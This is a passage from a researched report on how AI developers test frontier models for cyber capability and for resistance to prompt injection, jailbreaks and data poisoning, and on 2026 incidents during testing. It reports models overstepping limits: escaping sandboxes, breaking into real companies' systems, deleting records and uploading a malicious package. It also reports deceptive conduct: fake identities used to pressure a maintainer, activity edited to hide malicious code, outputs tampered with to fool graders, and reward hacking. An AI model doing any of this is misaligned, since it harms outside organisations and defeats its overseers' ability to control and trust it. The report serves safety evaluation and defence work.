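Developers therefore often rely on substitutes. Liu and colleagues used puzzle scores as a stand-in for uplift, although no human attacker took part. Developers also ask participants how much the model helped. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Mythos 5.2 system card on two exercises outside cybersecurity, in which 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Such statements are useful, but they are weaker evidence than a comparison group would give, because people can misjudge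 what they would have managed alone.

The need for these trials depends on how much the model does by itself. For phishing or research on a target, the person's contribution matters a great deal. When a model takes over a network without help, as in Zero Energy, the model supplies most of the skill, and a trial would mainly show whether a beginner could set it up.

### The thresholds

Test results feed into a developer's capability thresholds. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic handle cyber thresholds in different ways.

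OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of cyber capability. Version 2, from April 2025, classes a model as "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. The model could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

A model can also reach "Critical" in two ways. One is to find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human intervention. The other, as EconoTimes paraphrases it, is "turning high-level objectives into novel, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets".

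OpenAI rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High or lower. GPT-6 Astra became the first model rated Critical in September 2026, and GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra received the same rating in November. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system in expert-led tests, and built working exploits for them. *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026), a Korean forum post about OpenAI's announcement, notes that a skilled researcher can take weeks to find one such flaw in a well-maintained browser, and about as long again to turn it into a complete exploit.

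These results fit the definition of Critical, but applying it takes judgement because it doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" one must be. Zero Energy supports OpenAI's rating, since the models attacked a protected network in ways nobody had planned. A critic could still object that a network without a security team is only partly hardened.

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Test scores alone aren't enough to determine this, because the company also needs to estimate how many people would attack and how much damage they would do. Murray and colleagues show how uncertain such estimates are.

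Anthropic reports its cyber tests separately from the evaluations under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold changes in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concern automated AI research and biological and chemical weapons. The company assesses a new model's hacking ability by comparing it with earlier models. For example, it judged Claude Sonnet 5 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, and gave it safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. This method works well as long as the earlier models are a good guide to the risk, but outsiders can't check a model against a fixed threshold, as they can at least try to do with OpenAI's models.

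Even after setting a threshold, developers have to judge whether a model has reached it. Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards, argues that Anthropic's decisions under its scaling policy are "ultimately a function of vibes". The company gathers data, sees that the numbers have risen, and then decides whether they have risen enough. He thinks most of the decisions are good, but wants developers to state which number would have triggered a threshold. His example is biology, but the same request applies to cybersecurity. For example, developers could agree in advance that a model reaches the threshold if it solves a particular cyber range in half of its attempts.

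### Bigger budgets and missing safeguards

A model's score depends on how much computation it can use during the test. Testers usually measure this in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. AISI expects a higher limit would have raised the score, so its results are better read as a minimum estimate of what a model can do.

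Better software for running commands, keeping notes and recovering from errors can also raise a model's score, even if the model itself is unchanged. An attacker might build such software after the test, so a model that was safely below a threshold in March could be above it in June.

AISI publishes the number of steps completed at each token budget, so that readers can see whether progress has levelled off. OpenAI used the same research software for GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it likelier that the increase from 166 to 948 exploits came from the model rather than the software. These methods make comparisons fairer, but someone with more money or ingenuity might still get a better result. A cautious developer should therefore leave a margin between its test results and its threshold.

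Testers normally switch off a model's safeguards for cyber evaluations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains. Otherwise a low score might show only that the model had refused to help. Switching them off is the right choice for measuring ability, since a criminal might get around the safeguards, or someone who stole the model might train them away. But the results don't show what an ordinary customer can get the model to do. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users. One test of ability covers both, while the danger from public access to Fable also depends on how well its safeguards work.

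### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in real use. It might be less careful because it expects no real consequences. It might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, perhaps to avoid further restrictions. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

A model that recognizes a test can pretend to be unable to write an exploit, but it can't fake one that works, so low scores are less reliable than high ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy would be evidence of ability even if the model had known throughout that the network was artificial. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the same range are less conclusive, although nothing in AISI's results suggests that it was holding back.

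High scores can also be wrong because a model might reach the flag through a mistake in the test's set-up. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in tests. In Zero Energy, an early configuration error gave the models access to internal resources outside the boundary AISI had intended, though neither model obtained login credentials. Testers need to read the records of successful runs as closely as those of failed ones.

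Developers check what a model writes while it works for signs that it recognizes a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how someone is testing or grading it. It also describes a honeypot, bait that testers planted during difficult ExploitGym problems to see whether the model would exploit it. But reading a model's reasoning helps only if that reasoning is informative. InfoQ notes that the system card reports a substantial decline in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning.

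Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by making them more realistic or by using tasks in real software, which gives fewer signs of a test. Neither method proves that a model that failed was using its full ability.

### When every model passes

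A test is no longer useful for comparing the strongest models once they all get nearly everything right. In April, Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of AISI's "Apprentice" puzzles, and GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 did about as well, according to the trade publication UC Today. The Last Ones showed a difference between the models that the puzzles had not.

The same problem confused the public debate about Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that scores were already close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare it with GPT-5.5. Those benchmarks could hardly show how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits. Epoch AI then combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's earlier trend, with a plausible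 range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks test exploit building, so the index measures less well how good models are at finding flaws.

Testers mostly respond to improving models by building harder tests, but the models are catching up quickly. AISI had expected the Zero Energy test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, so comparing their success rates on this test no longer shows which is better.

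Developers can still compare models by cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run cost $429, about two and a half times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's. Cost per run is close to what Rodriguez and colleagues wanted developers to track.

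## How do developers test whether an AI system can itself be attacked?

Zero Energy tested what a model could do to someone else's network, but developers also need to know how attackers could exploit the model itself. Skill at hacking does little to protect a model, since one that can take over a company network may still follow an instruction hidden in an email.

Most published tests cover prompt injection and jailbreaks. Developers publish much less about tampering during development, which is harder to test for.

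### What counts as a success

Developers usually measure the attack success rate, which is the number of attacks that work divided by the number tried. To test for prompt injection, they give an agent an ordinary job, such as fixing a program, and plant a hostile instruction in something it will read. They decide beforehand what harm would count as a successful attack, such as a private file leaving the test environment, and then check whether it happened.

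Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports the attack success rate both as the share of all attempts that succeed and as the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. It gives most results with and without added defences, such as probes that check incoming material for possible planted instructions. The results without defences describe the model itself, while those with defences are closer to what a customer gets.

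### From one attempt to two hundred

An attacker who fails can usually try again. In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5 without the probes, 2.68% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5, 0.3% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in seven scenarios.

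The calculation for the email assistant, which treated attempts as independent, would give 99.6% for Opus 5, well above the 68% of scenarios the attacker actually broke. The estimate is too high because successful attacks are concentrated in some scenarios, while others hold through all 200 attempts. A company deploying an agent therefore needs the attack success rate for work like its own, since the average could be far too high or too low.

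How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the kind of work the model is doing. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attacks failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In Anthropic's September results, Fable 5.1 did far better at this kind of computer use, with two of 2,800 attacks succeeding, in two of 14 scenarios. The two sets of results may come from different versions of the attacker, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

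An attacker can also make one attempt on each of many victims, for example by sending the same hostile email to a thousand inboxes. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. But attempts that send the same email to copies of the same model aren't independent. Depending on how good the attack is, it might fail everywhere or work on a large share of the inboxes.

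### Attackers who adapt

The simplest test replays a fixed set of known attacks. It makes models easy to compare, but it doesn't try another wording when one fails, as a real attacker would.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, shows how misleading fixed tests can be. The team tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. These worked by changing the wording around the model's instructions, retraining the model, filtering its inputs or outputs, or relying on a secret check. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Those results were probably honest, but they came from tests against weak attackers. When Nasr and colleagues used attackers that revised their attempts in response to each defence, they achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants,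 who collectively beat every defence they faced.

Anthropic's figures changed almost as sharply when Gray Swan, a security company, strengthened its automated attacker. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on the same 40 coding scenarios, for models using extended reasoning.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Earlier attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
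| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but less safe against the stronger one, so a customer who chose between them based on the first results might have chosen badly. The probes lowered the attack success rate for all four models. Even with the probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

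Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it later attacked. Real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and repeated attempts may get them noticed, so the 57% figure shouldn't be read as a forecast. The lower figures aren't forecasts either, because anyone can buy access to a popular model and practise on it before attacking somebody else's agent.

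The tests also exposed a problem with how the safeguards interact. When Fable 5.1's filter flags a request as hacking, the product sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger attacker's test, and every successful attack went through the older model. None succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, since the filter had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking. But it does show why developers should test the whole product, since the filter was sending attacks to a model on which some of them succeeded.

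### Comparing one developer with another

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that it built with AISI, CAISI and several developers. It uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on many models. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. For most of the other models, the chance was between 24% and 53%.

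These results come from Anthropic's own system card, and the benchmark uses fixed attacks. Fable 5.1 looks nearly safe on it, but without the probes, the stronger adaptive attacker succeeded against the model in 38 of 40 coding scenarios.

OpenAI trained an automated attacker of its own, GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results from August 2026. When GPT-Red acted as a user trying to override the model's higher-priority instructions, about 0.05% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. When it hid instructions in material supplied through a tool, 3.77% of attacks on Sol succeeded, as did 3.32% and 2.94% of attacks on two related models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates come from different attackers and scenarios, so they don't show which company's models are safer.

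Anthropic has released several models since Fable 5.1, which Fable 5.2 replaced in November. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test the company reported, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports progress for Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model for quick, repetitive work. This is useful because companies are likely to use such models to process large volumes of mail and web pages.

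A developer's headline result can hide worse results on other tests. Anthropic ran several tests on Mythos 5 and highlighted its result on Gray Swan's benchmark, the best so far. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, pointed out in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the same system card showed the model and its safeguards getting worse at blocking prompt injection. Simula objected that Anthropic had reported this decline quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

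### Measuring jailbreaks

A leaked file is a clear failure, but it is harder to tell whether a jailbreak has succeeded, because an answer about hacking may contain only textbook information. After Fable 5's release, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information, SecurityWeek reported.

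Anthropic grades a jailbreak by how much it adds to what the attacker could already do, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that is severe on all four measures is "critical". The company has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but does not expect its filters to be perfect.

In OpenAI's published tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker could still get through. OpenAI also uses filters to check for harmful content, looks for abuse afterwards, and is more cautious with accounts it considers riskier.

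A model could get a perfect score for refusing malicious requests by refusing everything, so testers also check whether it still does legitimate work. In Anthropic's coding product, without the extra safeguards, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of permitted ones, which included testing websites for weaknesses. Opus 5 refused fewer malicious requests (83.6%) and helped with slightly more permitted ones (99.7%).

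### Outside testers and bug bounties

A developer's own staff may share its blind spots, so companies also hire outsiders to attack their models. Before Fable 5.1's release, the firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get it to reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws. The testers sent more than 6,500 requests and did not get a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one by also using a weaker model. A second firm, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts without getting anything it could turn into a weapon.

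Those results are encouraging, but 74 hours is less than two weeks' work for one person. A bug bounty, which pays anyone who finds a flaw, can attract many more people. Anthropic tested its *Constitutional Classifiers*, filters that block help with weapons of mass destruction, in 2024 and 2025. In a bounty lasting about two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on all the forbidden questions. The company then opened a revised version to the public for a week. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The larger number of attackers may not fully explain the different result, because the revised version also blocked fewer legitimate questions than the prototype.

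Unlike a one-off test, bounties can continue after release, when customers connect the model to tools that nobody tried in the laboratory. But they can't measure how common a flaw is, because participants stop when they find something worth reporting and seldom record every failure.

Companies have no agreed standard for how hard outside testers should try to attack an AI system. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would do most for AI security. Specifications for top-tier red teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Several contributors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked its reviewers to watch for bias. The recommendation is still sensible, because a customer who reads "external experts tested the model" can't tell whether the testing took three days or three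 months.

### Poisoned data, hidden behaviour and borrowed software

Prompt injection and jailbreaks leave a record of inputs and outputs, but a poisoned model may behave normally until its input contains the signal the attacker chose. A tester who doesn't know that signal could run thousands of tests and see nothing wrong.

Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to make models produce gibberish in response to a chosen phrase. This held for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The models were small by current standards and the behaviour was harmless, but the result is evidence against the idea that a huge training set dilutes a small amount of poison.

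Checks on the data have to start before training. Developers can record where each source came from, restrict who can change it, remove duplicates and suspicious material, and keep a fixed copy so that investigators can trace a problem later. They also need to review the exercises used in later training, which can teach a model unwanted behavior even without an attacker. Anthropic found that some of its computer-use exercises had accidentally rewarded Mythos 5.1 for guessing login credentials, and that this behavior had spread to other computer-use exercises. The company audited the whole set and removed the faulty exercises from future training runs.

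After training, developers look for hidden behaviour directly. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary safety training often fails to remove such behaviour from models deliberately trained to misbehave on a signal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), one group trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could use the model but, like most outside testers, had no access to its weights or training data.

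Anthropic relies partly on such exercises in its August risk report. It argues that its experience with deliberately corrupted training makes severe, pervasive hidden problems in its models "somewhat unlikely", and it rates the risk that somebody engineered one as low. These judgements draw on several kinds of evidence, some of which are harder to interpret for newer models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had influenced a choice. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

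Compromised software is a more familiar problem. AI developers build on many open-source packages, and an attacker who alters one can reach everyone who installs it. In December 2022, for example, some people who installed the test version of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, automatically received a malicious package that attackers had planted. The checks are mostly standard. Developers keep an inventory of every component, install only fixed versions, and use digital signatures or fingerprints to detect changes. Downloaded models need the same checks because some file formats can run code when a user opens them. A matching fingerprint shows only that the file hasn't changed since its publisher issued it, so it doesn't help if the publisher's copy was already compromised.

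### What the public checklists ask for

Several public documents help developers decide what to test. NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and is drafting "control overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security measures to AI. MITRE maintains ATLAS, the AI counterpart to its ATT&CK catalogue. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, lists the ten main risks for applications built on language models. ETSI, a European standards body, has issued the standard EN 304 223, which is based on a British code of practice.

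| Document | Status | What it asks for before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST taxonomy | Final; current edition from March 2025 | Sets no tests, but gives testers common names for attacks and defences |
| NIST control overlays | In draft, following a concept paper of August 2025 | Security measures chosen for a particular use, such as a single agent or a group of agents |
| MITRE ATLAS | A catalogue that MITRE keeps updating | Sets no tests, but offers known techniques and real cases for planning them |
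| OWASP Top 10 | 2025 edition, with a separate list for agents since December 2025 | Checks for ten weaknesses; prompt injection is first, supply chain third and poisoning fourth |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard, announced in January 2026 | Security testing of every model and system before release, preferably by independent testers |

Only the ETSI standard comes close to a rule that testing must happen before release. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal, and developers who follow it should also share their findings with the organisations that will run the system. It is voluntary unless a law, contract or customer requires it.

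None of the five sets a maximum attack success rate. A developer could follow all of them, find that an adaptive attacker succeeds more than half the time, and still release the model. A universal limit would be hard to write because the rate depends heavily on the attacker and the scenario. A standard could more easily require developers to publish how many attempts were made, whether the attacker adapted, and which defences were on.

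### If nobody can fix prompt injection

The test results fit David C's view that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. Training and filters have greatly cut success rates, but better attackers have repeatedly pushed them back up. Better defences are still worth having because they make attacks harder and stop careless attempts, but they are a poor basis for giving an agent access to something its owner can't risk losing.

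OpenAI similarly advised designers in March 2026 to limit the impact of successful attacks and not rely on recognising every hostile input, according to a summary by Penligent, a security company. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among all the proposals.

In Anthropic's auto mode, probes inspect what the model reads, and a separate filter blocks dangerous actions. Both are classifiers and can make mistakes. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a browser agent in 110 scenarios, with ten attacks in each. Of the 1,100 attacks, 29 succeeded without these defences and none succeeded with them. But Anthropic's testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how well auto mode would work against an attacker who had studied it.

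Stricter designs rely on fixed rules. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that plans its steps from the user's request before it reads any untrusted material. Ordinary software then limits where each piece of data can go, so a hostile email can't add a step or choose a new recipient. With these guarantees, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. Some companies would accept that loss for an agent that handles payments or medical records. The design is better suited to tasks that an agent can plan in advance than to open-ended research, where each page may determine what to read next.

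Limits on actions don't help when the attacker only wants to change the model's answer. If an applicant's hidden text wins them a high score from the recruiter's CV-scoring tool, the employer is misled even if the tool has no access to files or email. The employer could have a person read the CVs before deciding, but that would lose much of the time the tool was meant to save.

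## What happened when models under test broke into real systems?

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Nobody had told the models to attack those organisations. Separately, agents in a UK government test tried to deceive real people.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI had all switched off the usual cyber safeguards, as testers normally do, so the test environment was the main protection for everyone outside it.

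### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software packages through a server inside the company. That server had internet access and flaws OpenAI didn't know about.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes warning signs from May onwards. During training, an agent that could not find a file left a note on the package server asking other agents for it. Other agents began leaving notes too, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board.

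On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' heavy use made the server unavailable, and investigators found that someone had taken administrator control of it. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and within two days the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

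The agents were looking for the answers to their test exercises and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. Between 10 and 13 July, they used login credentials they had found exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers and copy four private code repositories. They gained administrator-level access across several groups of servers less than 13 hours after first getting in.

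Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. An employee who helped write the company's account of the incident said that the agents had only simulated their destructive commands to its cloud services. The agents avoided breaking things, but they still entered systems and took data.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies worked out they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI published the news on 21 July.

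### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within about a day. The first search missed some runs, and staff found a fourth incident in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

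All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

| Model | What it did | Known harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic's preliminary view is that this case was no more severe than the others |
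| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four runs | Took credentials, reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software | 15 systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database |
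| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Gained access to that company's system, then stopped when it recognised the system as real |

The models mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the break-in.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. It argued that Claude had been told it was in a simulation and had, perhaps reasonably, believed it. In September, after analyzing the first three cases more closely, Anthropic revised this view and concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that their surroundings were real. It also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

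The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the record of the incident and added clearer signs that the target was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident, without the preceding events. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but it interpreted them differently when it had a task to finish.

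Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and it uses the term "recklessness" for the willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise.

### The UK government's test

The model behaved more deceptively in a test that AISI ran between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

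AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools. It had not told them to leave systems outside the test alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. Mythos 5 also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used its accounts.

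On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped all runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI found no real-world harm from the behaviour, though it admitted that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented harm.

Anthropic found no concealment in its own four cases, but some of OpenAI's agents erased or tampered with their outputs so that the automated grader wouldn't notice they had cheated. OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to fool human reviewers.

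### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed its own case on 5 August. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Muse Spark model internet access, and the model had then exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* carried a report that the model had also changed the company's internal systems. Meta wouldn't give more details about what its model did, according to WUWM (2026). In September, Google confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express put the number at three.

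Anthropic and Meta both relied on the testing company Irregular, so its mistakes affected both developers. A developer that hires outside testers therefore has to check the testers' equipment too.

### Pauses, sealed networks and a faster stop

OpenAI stopped all work with the research model on 25 July. On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company had isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If staff could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert, they were expected to pause the run.

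These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an internal research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment, and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

The company then moved this work into an offline environment and had its strongest models attack the boundaries. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists their findings, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. These results are a reason not to rely on any one barrier.

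Under the rules OpenAI described in November, the company trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Research jobs must also stop producing output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

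The automatic stop is probably the more important of the two, because the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. In June, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and let the run continue, a decision that a faster switch would not have changed.

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July and later restarted them with a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also reports that the company paused its higher-risk training exercises for several weeks. Less than two weeks before publishing this, Anthropic was arguing that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's pause was narrower than OpenAI's, but the two statements are hard to reconcile.

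Organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to sealing the sandbox off from the internet by default, verifying this before every evaluation, checking that the task is solvable, stating what is out of bounds and monitoring each run as it happens. Anthropic wants boundaries phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). A claim may be false, as it was in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and the model then has to interpret the discrepancy.

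AISI, which no longer allows internet access by default, is adding live monitoring of its own.

### Faulty tests or faulty models?

Security specialists disagree about what went wrong. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar treats OpenAI's case as mainly a failure of containment and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's. There is good evidence for this reading. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

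Some tests also gave the models a reason to look for a way around them. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, emphasizes the models' own actions, which he calls "genie behavior". OpenAI's case supports him, because its agents were blocked from the internet and broke through the restriction. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) also distinguishes OpenAI's case from the incidents at Meta and Anthropic, which resulted from configuration errors.

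Differences between models are further evidence that behaviour matters. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about a fifth of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the other five models took none in 44 runs. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident that Anthropic built later, Mythos 5 was willing to do severe harm in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

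Flawed training exercises are part of the explanation. OpenAI found that its research model had sometimes earned rewards for breaking into off-limits parts of its environment, and that this probing became more common as training went on. Anthropic tested this explanation by deliberately training a model on 80 exercises that were open to cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a Claude Opus variant trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's production models never did.

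Anthropic also admits a mistake in training Mythos 5. It had built some exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was blocked, but worried that they made the model lazy. Staff preferred a version trained without these exercises, and the company released it. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

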